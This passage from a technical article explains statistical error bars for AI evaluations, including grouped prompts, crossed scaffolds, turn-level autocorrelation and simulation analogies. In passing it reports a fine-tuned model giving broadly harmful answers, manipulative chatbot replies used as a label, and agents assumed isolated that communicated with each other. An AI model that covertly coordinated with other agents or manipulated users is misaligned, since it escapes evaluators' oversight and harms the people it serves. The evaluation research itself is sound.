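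#### Comparing two models

For a paired comparison of two models on grouped questions, the evaluator applies the same formula to the score differences. Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference δ. For 80% power at the 5% significance level it is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

where ω² is the variance across questions of the difference in pass probability, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' within-question variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per question.

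Miller's example assumes no run-to-run noise, pass probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Under these assumptions, detecting a three-point difference takes 727 questions. Miller gets 969 by setting ω² to 1/9, but the assumptions give 1/12. If each passage has ten questions and the differences have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect of 1.9 raises the number from 727 to about 1,380.

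### Averaging within groups does not assume a correlation of 1

In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight language models refer users who mention symptoms of depression or anxiety to professional help. The 840 prompts cover 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, with five wordings of each. To test whether added context, such as an instruction to play a fictional character, changes the referral rate, they averaged the results within each symptom and ran paired t-tests on the 42 averages. They call this conservative in a footnote because it "assumes a correlation of 1.0" between all samples for a symptom. Evaluators sometimes avoid grouping because they think it throws away data.

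The method is valid for any correlation within the groups. The average of m scores with intraclass correlation ρ has variance σ²[1 + (m−1)ρ]/m, and the t-test uses the observed spread of the 42 averages, so its result already reflects ρ.

With a referral rate of 60% and 20 prompts for each of 42 symptoms, the symptom averages have a standard deviation of 11 points if ρ is 0. Dividing by √42 gives a standard error of 1.7 points, the same as for 840 independent scores. If ρ is 0.1, the averages spread out more and the standard error is 2.9 points. It reaches 7.6 points only if ρ is 1. An evaluator who divides the variance of single scores by 42, rather than the variance of the symptom averages, is assuming that ρ is 1.

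Averaging into 42 groups leaves 41 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.02 instead of 1.96 and the interval is 3% wider.

The tests by Benson and colleagues may still be conservative, but for a different reason. The t-test counts differences between symptoms as sampling error, which is necessary only if the claim extends beyond the 42 symptoms tested. Those symptoms come from two standard questionnaires with 21 items each.

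### Templates, rare failures and uneven groups

The design effect reduced the effective sample size of Kaur's template-based prompts to about 29% of the nominal size. It applies to the variance of an average, but safety tests often produce no harmful replies, and then every group average is zero and so is the grouped standard error.

Evaluators can instead report an upper limit on the harm rate. If 525 independent prompts produce no harmful reply, the 95% upper limit is 0.57%. If the prompts came from 21 templates with 25 prompts each and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 154, and the same formula gives 1.9%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each template's harm rate from a beta distribution. In this example, that model gives a limit of about 1.2%. The substitution gives too high a limit because the design effect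 describes the variance of the number of harmful replies, while the limit depends on the chance of seeing none.

When a test produces no harmful replies, the evaluator has to take ρ from other data, because the test contains no information about whether such replies cluster.

The largest possible group is a whole test. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state.

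Uneven groups cost more than their average size suggests. If the groups have sizes m_c, the design effect is

1 + (m* − 1)ρ, with m* = Σ m_c²/n

The value m* is the average size of the group that a randomly chosen score belongs to, so large groups count more. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a model trained on a narrow set of bad advice gave harmful answers to unrelated questions in 27.7% of 2,100 replies. The replies came from 83 prompts, but eight of the prompts supplied 1,200 replies. Grouped by prompt, the average group has 25 replies, while m* is 91.

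Nadaf used the prompt as the unit of analysis and reported a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the replies as independent would give an interval of 25.8% to 29.6%, about 3.5 times too narrow. If the rate weights every reply equally, this ratio implies a ρ of only about 0.12. Spreading the same 2,100 replies evenly over the 83 prompts would have reduced the design effect from about 12 to 4.

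### When there are few groups

Correct grouping can leave very few groups, which makes intervals based on the grouped standard error too narrow. For equal-sized groups with normally distributed averages, the table shows the combined effect of omitting the k−1 correction and using the usual multiplier of 1.96.

| Number of groups | Grouped ÷ true standard error | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Correct t multiplier |
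|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 60% | 12.7 |
| 6 | 91% | 87% | 2.57 |
| 20 | 97% | 93% | 2.09 |
| 60 | 99% | 94% | 2.00 |

As when there are few blocks, the simplest correction is to multiply the standard error by √(k/(k−1)) and use the t multiplier for k−1 degrees of freedom. Under the table's assumptions, this restores 95% coverage for any number of groups, although an interval from two groups is too wide to be useful.

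The table's assumptions often fail in practice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups and puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups, compared with 7% to 9% under the table's assumptions. Uneven groups are one reason for higher rates. Nadaf's 83 prompts, for example, count as roughly 23 equal ones when differences between prompts dominate the error.

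#### Hierarchical models

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, tested intervals on simulated benchmarks with 2, 6, 20 and 60 groups and an average of five questions per group. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the multiplier of 1.96.) For each number of groups, they drew 100 true pass rates and generated 200 datasets from each. With few groups, intervals from Miller's formula contained the true rate too rarely. Of the methods they compared, only a hierarchical Bayesian model gave intervals with the right coverage for every number of groups.

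The model has an overall pass rate θ and a number d that controls how similar the groups' pass rates are. Each group's pass rate is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1−θ), which implies an intraclass correlation of 1/(1+d). The program draws many pairs of θ and d from a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data. It weights each pair by the probability of the observed group results given that pair. The interval covers the middle 95% of the weighted θ values.

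With few groups, many values of d are plausible, so the interval widens to account for them. When the model passes every question, the interval still has a sensible width, whereas the grouped standard error falls to zero.

The simulation favours this model because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same distributions that the model uses as its prior. When they tried priors that did not match the data, coverage was generally still at least as good as with the normal intervals. Their main comparison also leaves out the t-interval on group averages, which should fix much of the problem with six or more groups. The case for the Bayesian model is strongest with fewer than six groups, or with pass rates near 0% or 100%. With two or three groups, the prior strongly influences the answer, so evaluators should report the prior and try another.

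*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares naive intervals, a bootstrap of single items, the group bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian regression on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. On the agent benchmark, the group bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data, while the regression's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to it.

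That stability is useful, but it does not show that the intervals have the right coverage. Hierarchical models pull noisy estimates towards a common value, which makes the estimates steadier even if that value is wrong. In the paper's tests, the regression was also less biased on the question-answering benchmarks, which is stronger evidence in its favour.

### When groups cross

Some groups do not fit inside one another. If an evaluator runs every task with every scaffold, each score belongs to one task and one scaffold, and neither kind of group contains the other. Statisticians call such groups crossed. For an average over n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds with one run of each combination, the variance is

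Var(x̄) = σ_I²/n_i + σ_A²/n_a + σ_e²/(n_i n_a)

where σ_I² is the variance between tasks, σ_A² the variance between scaffolds, and σ_e² everything else. More tasks reduce the first and last terms but leave the second unchanged.

Grouping by task misses the scaffold term because every task average includes the same scaffolds. Suppose σ_I² is 0.15, σ_e² is 0.09, and scaffolds differ by a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 tasks and two scaffolds, grouping by task gives a standard error of 4.4 points, while the true value for new tasks and new scaffolds is 5.7. With 1,000 tasks, the calculated standard error falls to 1.4 points but the true one falls only to 3.8, so adding tasks makes the error bar less trustworthy.

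Based on the covariance table, the evaluator can correct the variance estimate by adding the variance grouped by task to the variance grouped by scaffold, then subtracting the variance grouped by each combination of task and scaffold, which the first two both include. This works only with enough tasks and enough scaffolds. With two scaffolds, for example, the scaffold term has only one degree of freedom.

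Crossed groups, where each prompt belongs to two groups at once, are easy to overlook. Benson and colleagues used ten texts for each type of misleading context, and prompts about all 42 symptoms share those texts. Averaging by symptom gives the uncertainty for those ten texts, but the uncertainty of a claim about fictional characters in general also depends on which ten characters they chose. Their finding for fictional characters probably holds, since referrals fell by more than half for most models. For a smaller effect, the error bar would also need to include the variation between characters.

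#### What more tasks can do for a ranking

A scaffold that raises every model's score equally does not change which model is best. When Hardy and colleagues measured how reliably agent benchmarks rank models, they therefore left out σ_A² and kept the variance σ_MA² that arises when some models benefit more than others from a particular scaffold. Their reliability coefficient is

σ_M² / [σ_M² + σ_IM²/n_i + σ_MA²/n_a + σ_e²/(n_i n_a)]

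where σ_M² is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, and σ_IM² comes from tasks that suit some models better than others. As the number of tasks grows, the coefficient approaches σ_M²/(σ_M² + σ_MA²/n_a), which is below 1 whenever σ_MA² is positive.

On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing with 300 tasks, reliability was 0.148, and adding unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Only two of the nine main benchmarks could exceed a reliability of 0.75 by adding tasks alone. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings on Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

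The same data are much more reliable for the narrower task of ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 for these combinations, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for the models alone. Someone choosing an agent to deploy can use the ranking of combinations, because the scaffold is part of the product.

Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading tasks over more benchmarks to support claims about models across many kinds of work. They project that the same total number of tasks would give a reliability of 0.75 if drawn from nine benchmarks, compared with 0.44 if drawn from one. About 14 tasks from each of the nine would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144, while the full set cost more than $47,000.

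### Testing for a shared session effect

Sessions are also crossed with tasks when each session runs the full benchmark. A slow server or faulty tool may then lower the scores of many tasks in the same session. This effect can be detected in the spread of whole-benchmark scores across sessions, but not by grouping scores by task.

A run that passes with probability p has variance p(1−p), or p − p². Averaged over the tasks, p is pass@1, the expected score from one run of each task. The average of p² is pass^2, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed. If all runs are independent given their tasks, the scores of repeated passes over the same N tasks should have a standard deviation of

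√((pass@1 − pass^2)/N)

To estimate pass^2, the evaluator counts the successes c in R runs of each task and averages c(c−1)/(R(R−1)) over the tasks. In the earlier 99-task example, pass^2 is 53.9%, and the formula again gives 2.5 points.

The observed variance minus the expected variance estimates the size of the session effect. To test for the effect formally, the evaluator multiplies the ratio of observed to expected variance by the number of passes minus one and compares the result with the chi-squared distribution.

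With ten passes, the observed standard deviation must be at least 1.37 times the one expected from independent runs to be significant at the 5% level. Ten passes have an 80% chance of detecting a session effect only if the effect's own standard deviation is at least about 1.5 times the expected one, so they can reliably detect only large effects.

#### Ten passes over 500 software bugs

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs, with ten passes over 500 tasks in each of 12 settings, which suits this test. They show pass^2 only as a point on a graph, but the text gives pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, and pass^5, the chance that all five do, for two of the settings.

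For a task with pass probability p, the gap between these two numbers is 5p(1−p)[1 − p(1−p)]. Since pass@1 − pass^2 equals p(1−p), which is at most 1/4, it lies between the gap divided by 5 and the gap divided by 3.75.

| Setting | pass@5 | pass^5 | Expected standard deviation, in points | Observed standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold | 52.9% | 15.5% | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.5 |
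| Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold | 76.2% | 49.1% | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.1 |

Neither setting shows a significant session effect. The differences between passes are about as large as independent chance variation on 500 tasks would produce. But ten passes are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the DeepSWE-preview scores are compatible with a session effect with a standard deviation of up to two points.

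If all ten passes ran at the same time on the same servers, a fault would have shifted their scores together without widening the spread between them. Measuring differences between sessions requires running the passes in separate sessions. The test also misses faults that raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others by similar amounts, because these cancel in the overall score.

Runs can also influence one another directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that agents assumed to be isolated had communicated with each other, so evaluators have to check that runs are independent.

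#### Keeping session differences out of a comparison

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of rewarding an agent during training and re-evaluated the untrained model in each of five batches. The untrained model's score, based on checks of the database after each customer-service task, ranged from 49.6% to 59.7%, a wider gap than the 7.9 points between the best and worst training methods. With about 19 tasks per batch, luck in individual runs could account for the whole range, so it does not prove a session effect. Even so, a range this large makes it unsafe to compare one method's score from the first batch with another's from the fifth.

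They instead compared the competing methods within the same batch. A fault that affects both methods equally then cancels out of the difference between them, just as task difficulty does when two models attempt the same tasks.

A single model's score is not protected in this way. If session effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, running the benchmark five times in one session leaves their contribution to the standard error at 2 points, while running it once in each of five independent sessions reduces that contribution to 0.9 points.

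## Turns within a conversation or agent run

Turns of one conversation are linked more directly than tasks that ran during the same session fault, because the model reads the earlier turns before it writes the next one. Of all evaluation data, long conversations and agent runs most resemble a molecular simulation. But a simulation program computes each frame from the atoms' current positions and velocities, while a language model usually has the whole history in its context. Its output can depend on something that happened a hundred turns earlier, so the correlation between turns may fade slowly or not at all.

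### How earlier turns affect later ones

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's mistakes cause further mistakes. The models had a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

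They then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length also lowered accuracy independently of earlier errors. If one error makes the next more likely, errors cluster and the scores are positively autocorrelated.

Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. The task matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models could keep a simpler count, which rose by one each turn, under conditions where they failed to keep the running total. A correlation between neighbouring turns measured for one model and task may therefore be wrong for another.

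Reasoning does not always make turns independent. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced an agent's task description with a meaningless placeholder but kept its history and current observation. The agent could ask for clarification instead of acting. In a simulated household, GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 99.7% of responses when the context suggested an obvious next step, compared with 28.9% when a choice was still open. The agent's action at one step strongly influenced whether it acted at the next, even without a goal.

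### Metrics that carry old values forward

Some of the correlation comes from how evaluators compute the scores. A rolling average over the last five turns shares four of its five values with the one a turn earlier. If the original scores are independent, the rolling average's autocorrelation at lag t is 1 − t/5 for t up to 5, so neighbouring averages have a correlation of 0.8. A running total includes every earlier score, so the correlation between neighbouring totals approaches 1 in a long conversation. Changes in score from one turn to the next tend to alternate in sign, and if the scores are independent, neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5.

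Schessl measured these correlations in three public collections of human dialogue. The table compares them with the values expected in a long series of independent turns.

| Measure | Expected for independent turns | DailyDialog | MELD | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score of a single turn | 0 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| Change from the previous turn | −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.44 | −0.58 |
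| Rolling average, 5 turns | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Rolling average, 20 turns | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Running total | close to 1 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Switchboard, whose telephone conversations average more than 100 turns, comes close to the expected values. Dialogues in the other two collections average 11 or 12 turns, too few to fill a 20-turn window. Autocorrelation estimates from such short series are too low.

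Smoothing scores does not change the uncertainty of their average, apart from small differences at the ends of the conversation. A five-turn rolling average has one fifth of the variance of a single score, but its variance inflation factor g is 1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 5, which cancels the reduction. An evaluator who applies the usual formula to the smoothed values leaves out g and gets an error bar that is too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

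### An average and a correlation need different formulas

Researchers who study conversations often test whether two turn-by-turn series are correlated, for example whether repetitive replies are also more manipulative. The inflation factor for such a correlation differs from the factor for an average.

For an average score with geometric decay, the factor is (1+c)/(1−c). A sample correlation is essentially an average of products, in which each turn contributes its deviation in one series times its deviation in the other. If the two series are unrelated, the autocorrelation of these products at any lag is the product of the two autocorrelations. With neighbour correlations c_x and c_y, it is (c_x c_y)ᵗ at lag t. The same geometric sum then gives

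n_eff = n (1 − c_x c_y) / (1 + c_x c_y)

Schessl works through an example with 200 turns, a metric with c_x = 0.8 and a label with c_y = 0.33. The product is 0.264, so the 200 turns count as 116.5 independent ones. For an observed correlation of 0.15, this correction raises the p-value from 0.034 to 0.11, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. For estimating the metric's average, the 200 turns count as only 22 independent ones.

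Applying the formula for an average to a correlation can therefore exaggerate the loss of information. In this example, it would raise the p-value to 0.50. If the label has no autocorrelation, the product of the two autocorrelations is zero, and serial correlation in the metric alone does not invalidate the usual test.

The two-series formula goes back to a 1935 paper by Maurice Bartlett. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, describe a later version that allows any pattern of decay. It divides n by 1 + 2Σ r_x(t) r_y(t), where r_x(t) and r_y(t) are the two autocorrelations at lag t. To show what can happen without a correction, they correlated activity in one region of a resting person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain, where any relationship is a coincidence. Under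 the usual test, 40 of the 114 correlations were significant, when about six should have been. Their own correction for autocorrelation reduced the number to three.

Both versions of the formula assume that the true correlation is zero. This assumption suits a significance test, but Afyouni and colleagues found that the older corrections fail when the series are correlated. An evaluator who wants a confidence interval around a substantial correlation needs their more general method or resampling.

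### Schessl's 202 conversations

Schessl's main study shows how much the choice of correction matters in practice. It uses 202 conversations with four chatbots, containing 11,639 turns in total. A turn is a user's prompt and the model's reply. The conversations range from 5 to 507 turns, with a median of 35.

A model judge marked every turn for three features, including whether the reply was manipulative. Schessl tested 113 pairs, each matching one of the 66 metrics with a label. Under the usual test, which pools all turns as if they were independent, 65 of the correlations were significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard adjustment that limits the expected share of false findings across many tests.

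All 65 remained significant at the 5% level when Schessl applied the two-series formula. Only 35 did so after resampling whole conversations.

The program uses a group bootstrap, which resamples whole conversations, and recomputes the correlation in each of 2,000 resampled datasets. If b of the new correlations have the opposite sign from the original, the p-value is 2(b+1)/2,001. The method keeps the order of turns within each conversation, so it doesn't require estimating c or choosing a block length.

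The formula changed little because the labels are only moderately persistent. The label for manipulative replies has a median correlation of 0.35 between neighbouring turns. Even for the most persistent metric, a running total of how strongly replies depend on prompts, the formula reduced the effective number of turns only from 11,395 to 6,260. That metric's correlation with manipulative replies is 0.186, which is about 20 standard errors from zero in the pooled test and 15 with the formula. Resampling gives a p-value of 0.059. If the resampled correlations are roughly normal, this corresponds to about 1.9 standard errors, and the 11,395 turns carry only as much information as about 100 independent turns.

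#### Why the formula misses most of the dependence

The formula uses correlations within each conversation, measured around that conversation's own average, so it ignores differences between those averages. If the metric is high throughout some conversations and low throughout others, and the label also varies by conversation, the metric and label can correlate by chance. A chance match in one long conversation then counts hundreds of times.

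For two unrelated variables, the design effect of their correlation is approximately

1 + (m − 1) ρ_x ρ_y

where m is the number of turns per conversation and ρ_x and ρ_y are the two intraclass correlations. Suppose 100 conversations have 50 turns each, 30% of the variance of both variables lies between conversations, and turns within a conversation are otherwise independent. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.09 = 5.4, so the 5,000 turns are worth about 920. The correlation between neighbouring turns, measured around each conversation's average, would be close to zero. The two-series formula would therefore leave the count at about 5,000.

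In Schessl's data, differences between conversation averages make up 40% of the variation in the manipulation label, and 56% and 60% of the variation in two of the cumulative metrics. Serial correlation accounts for part of these shares. But the correlation of 0.186 drops to 0.024 when each variable is measured relative to its average in the same conversation, so nearly all of that correlation came from differences between conversations.

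The same is true of many of the 35 correlations that survived. After that adjustment, 19 of them shrank by more than half and two changed sign. They may still show that conversations with high values of a metric contain more manipulative replies, but they are weak evidence that the metric can be used to identify the manipulative replies within a conversation.

#### Patterns that recur in every conversation

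Resampling conversations cannot remove an artefact that appears in all of them. One of Schessl's metrics is the change in a quantity computed over a 20-turn window. While the window fills, the quantity almost always rises (2,719 of 2,723 early changes were positive). Manipulative replies were also rarer in these early turns, at 16% compared with 30% later. Together, these patterns produced a correlation of −0.127 between the metric and manipulative replies, which remained significant after every correction. Among turns with full windows, the correlation was 0.008. Plotting each metric against turn number would reveal this kind of artefact.

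### False positives in simulated data

Nobody knows which of the correlations are real, so the drop from 65 findings to 35 does not show which method is right. Schessl therefore simulated datasets with the same conversation lengths and no true association. A correct test should find an association in about 5% of these datasets. The table gives the pooled test's false positive rates when the labels come from an underlying continuous series.

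| Neighbour correlation of the label | Metric: 0.2 | Metric: 0.7 | Metric: 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.35 | 6.1% | 13.7% | 20.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 36.8% | 65.4% |

As the formula predicts, the pooled test works well if either series has no serial correlation. But its false-positive rate reached 70.6% in the worst simulated setting. The two-series formula alone still produced rates as high as 52%. Resampling whole conversations produced rates between 4.7% and 6.3% in every setting.

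The formula failed even though these simulations contain no built-in differences between conversations. One reason is that short conversations make autocorrelation look weaker than it is. When the true neighbour correlations were 0.95 for the metric and 0.97 for the label, the average estimates were only about 0.78 and 0.61. With those estimates, the formula inflates the variance by a factor of 2.8, while the true values would give a factor of about 24 in a long conversation with geometric decay. Such a persistent series also changes little over 35 turns, so its slow drift looks like a fixed difference between conversations.

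Resampling makes it easier to miss real associations. Schessl's recommended test uses the larger of the p-values from the formula and from resampling. When the metric and label had neighbour correlations of 0.9 and 0.97, this test detected a true correlation of 0.05 only 28% of the time. The pooled test detected it 83% of the time, but it also gave false positives in 61% of datasets with no association.

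### Public dialogues

In the three public collections, almost every correlation that was significant in the pooled test remained significant after correction: all 23 in DailyDialog, all 11 in MELD and 18 of 19 in Switchboard. Labels in these collections, such as whether an utterance is a question, have correlations near or below zero between neighbouring turns, and each collection has at least a thousand conversations. Pooling turns therefore does not always produce false findings, although the tests' agreement on significance does not prove that the error bars were right.

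A fourth collection, AnnoMI, shows the effect on the error bars themselves. It contains transcripts from 119 videos of counselling demonstrations, in which experts labelled features such as clients talking about change. Schessl computed two 95% intervals for each of 24 correlations, one by resampling single utterances and the other by resampling whole videos. The intervals from whole videos were wider by a median factor of 1.725, which implies an effective sample size of about a third of the number of utterances. The factors ranged from 0.99 to 4.0, and the largest was for a running total of utterance length. The correlation between that total and talk about change had an interval of 0.08 to 0.15 from single utterances and −0.03 to 0.22 from whole videos.

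The factor was between 1.3 and 1.9 even for simple measures of single utterances, whose correlations between neighbouring utterances were near zero. An evaluator who checked only for serial correlation would have found no reason to widen those intervals.

### How far the results extend

The loss of 30 findings out of 65, or 46%, comes from one dataset, in which one of the four users supplied most of the turns. When Schessl left out one user at a time, the share of lost findings ranged from 43% to 68%, and eight of the 35 surviving correlations changed sign at least once. Conversations by the same person may resemble one another, so grouping by user would be better than grouping by conversation, but four users are too few for reliable intervals.

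Schessl worked alone and, after seeing initial results, chose how to handle undefined metric values at the start of conversations. Keeping the original values would have lowered the share of lost findings to 36%. The labels came from a model, by default Claude Opus 4.6. Each new batch began with the model's own labels for the previous five turns, so part of the labels' persistence may come from the model rather than the conversations. A linguist reviewed a sample, but nobody measured agreement between independent raters.

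A finding that loses significance under the corrected test may still be true, because that test is also less sensitive. The title of the first version of Schessl's paper, from April 2026, suggested that 42% of turn-level findings may be spurious. The current version drops that claim and describes the percentage as a disagreement between two procedures.

Some evidence favours the corrected test. In 36 held-out conversations, 10 of the 35 findings that had passed a strict form of the correction were significant again, compared with 2 of the 21 that had passed only the pooled test. One user dominated those conversations too. The simulations and the counselling data support resampling whole conversations more strongly than the 46% does.

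### Using whole conversations as blocks

The simplest way to estimate the error bar on an average score is to treat each conversation as one block and use the spread of the conversation averages. Averages within shorter blocks can still help show where the uncertainty comes from.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 conversations of 200 turns each. Scores within a conversation have a variance of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring turns, which inflates the variance of each conversation's average by a factor of 8.8. Serial correlation alone would then give the conversation averages a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 8.8/200), or 9.4 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 15 points, the remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11.7 points between conversations.

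The standard error of the overall average is 15/√20, or 3.4 points. An evaluator who corrected only for serial correlation would report 2.1 points, and one who treated all 4,000 turns as independent would report 0.7. Longer conversations would shrink the 9.4 points of error within conversations but not the 11.7 points of variation between them, so the evaluator should collect more conversations.

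Agent runs need the same treatment. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) resamples entire runs because the steps within a run are correlated. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which tests how well confidence scores predict an agent's success, resamples whole tasks. Resampling tasks is safer when the data include several runs of a task, since those runs share the task's difficulty. With only a few conversations or tasks, the evaluator should also use the t multiplier.

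### Counting turns or counting conversations

When conversations differ in length, the evaluator also has to decide whether the average should weight turns or conversations equally. Pooling all turns gives each turn equal weight, so longer conversations count for more. The longest conversation in Schessl's data contains 4.4% of the turns, nearly nine times the 0.5% weight it would get if every conversation counted equally. In Kong, Yao and colleagues' *TimeSage-MT* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis conversations with 4 to 20 turns, pooling would give the longest conversations five times the weight of the shortest.

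Medical researchers face the same choice when they assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary trial in which the treatment effect is 5 in three groups of ten people and 1 in three groups of a hundred. The average effect is about 1.4 if every person counts equally and 3 if every group counts equally. Both averages are correct, and which one to report depends on the question being studied.

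The choice between pooling all turns and averaging the conversations' pass rates matters when conversation length is related to the score, which is plausible for chatbots. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. Suppose 90 conversations have 10 turns each and a pass rate of 90%, while ten have 200 turns each and a pass rate of 60%. The pooled pass rate is 69%, but the average of the conversations' pass rates is 87%.

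The pooled rate is also less certain than one would expect from 100 conversations. The conversation containing a randomly chosen turn has 141 turns on average, so if differences between conversations dominate the error, the 100 conversations give only about as much precision as 21 conversations of equal length. Averaging the per-conversation rates weights all 100 equally, although the rates from short conversations are noisy.

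A company should count turns to measure what share of its model's replies are harmful, but count each conversation once to measure how well the model serves a typical conversation. The choice of unit can greatly change the reported rate. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages.

Statistical software can make this choice without the evaluator noticing. Kahan and colleagues warn that mixed-effects models, a common tool for grouped data, weight groups by their size and the intraclass correlation ρ, so a conversation with m turns gets a weight proportional to m/(1 + (m−1)ρ). With ρ = 0.05, the pass rate in the example would be 83%, which is neither the rate per turn nor the rate per conversation. If length is unrelated to the score, all these weightings estimate the same number, and the evaluator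 can choose the most precise one.

Many safety tests and agent tasks score the whole conversation or run, such as by whether the agent finished the job or whether any reply was harmful. Each conversation then has one score, so correlation between its turns no longer affects the error bar. But the score may depend heavily on length. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 10% of ten-turn conversations and 87% of 200-turn conversations contain a harmful reply.

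Evaluators can avoid mixing conversations or runs of different lengths by recording the turn at which the first failure occurs. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) does this for chatbots under repeated challenge and finds that the risk of a first inconsistent answer changes over the conversation. Schessl searched the literature and found only two outside studies, including this one, that handled dependence between turns statistically, although the search was not designed to measure how common such corrections are.

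Estimates of the risk of a first failure at late turns rest on few conversations, because those that have already failed no longer count. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the number remaining shrinks geometrically when the risk per step is constant. If 200 agent runs each have a 2% risk of failure per step, only about 27 have not failed after 100 steps. The estimated risk at the next step then has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the risk itself.

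## When one long run does not represent other runs

Two runs of the same agent on the same job can go very differently. One may fail within a few steps while the other works well for hundreds. A single run, however long, may therefore not show how the agent usually performs. Molecular simulators can often rely on one long run because they assume that the system is ergodic, meaning that, given enough time, it visits every relevant state in proportion to that state's probability. The average over time within one run then equals the average over many runs. Block averaging needs this assumption too, because it measures only the variation that appeared in the run.

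Brown and Lemkul (2025) point out in *Robustness in biomolecular simulations* that full ergodicity would take essentially infinite simulation time. A real simulation tends to get stuck in one shape of the molecule because large changes of shape are unlikely within the nanoseconds or microseconds it covers.

Grossfield and colleagues picture the problem as two valleys with a ridge between them. The molecule moves quickly within a valley but rarely crosses the ridge. Estimating the share of time it spends in each valley requires many crossings, so the simulation must run far longer than the typical wait between them. In one simulation of about 3,000 nanoseconds, the protein rhodopsin switched from one main shape to another after roughly 800 nanoseconds and never switched back. It spent about 27% of the run in the first shape, but we can learn almost nothing about the long-term share from a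 single crossing.

### How simulators guard against a trapped run

Most simulations start from an artificial arrangement, such as a protein's shape in a crystal, which may never occur in water. Researchers therefore discard the start of the run. One popular method tries many cut-off points and keeps the one that leaves the largest effective sample size. Clark, Cole and Michel (2024), in *Robust Automated Truncation Point Selection for Molecular Simulations*, tested a family of such rules on artificial series. Some rules cut too early and left bias from the starting arrangement, while others cut too late, which discarded good data and raised the variance. Grossfield and colleagues warn that if the molecule rarely changes shape, choosing the cut-off by effective sample size may discard everything except the data from the last shape the molecule visited.

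Researchers also run several independent simulations, preferably from different starting shapes, and compare them. Blocks of one simulation are a poor substitute because they all share one starting point. *FE65 Recognition Rewires the Dynamic Contact Network of the Amyloid Precursor Protein* reports five simulations of 1,000 nanoseconds each. The researchers discarded the first 300 nanoseconds of each and compared the rest across simulations and across blocks of 140 nanoseconds.

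Lee, Jahanmahin and colleagues (2025), in *SAMTI*, ran each calculation eight times and divided the standard deviation of the eight results by the average standard error computed within each run. If every run samples the same states, this ratio should be close to 1. It stayed between 0.75 and 1.73 for a sodium ion in water, but exceeded 5 with some methods for a drug-like molecule whose bonds rotate slowly. Each run of that molecule had sampled a different set of shapes, so its standard error reflected only the variation among those shapes.

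Correcting for autocorrelation within each run does not account for differences between runs. In *Automated Adaptive Absolute Binding Free Energy Calculations*, the simulations looked settled, and the researchers thinned each one according to its own variance inflation factor g. In two stages of the calculation, repeated runs still differed significantly in more than 70% of the intermediate simulations, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Longer runs may not help. *Long Time Scale Ensemble Methods in Molecular Dynamics* followed proteins for up to 10 microseconds and found single long simulations at least as unreliable as single short ones.

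### Why agent runs stay on the path they started

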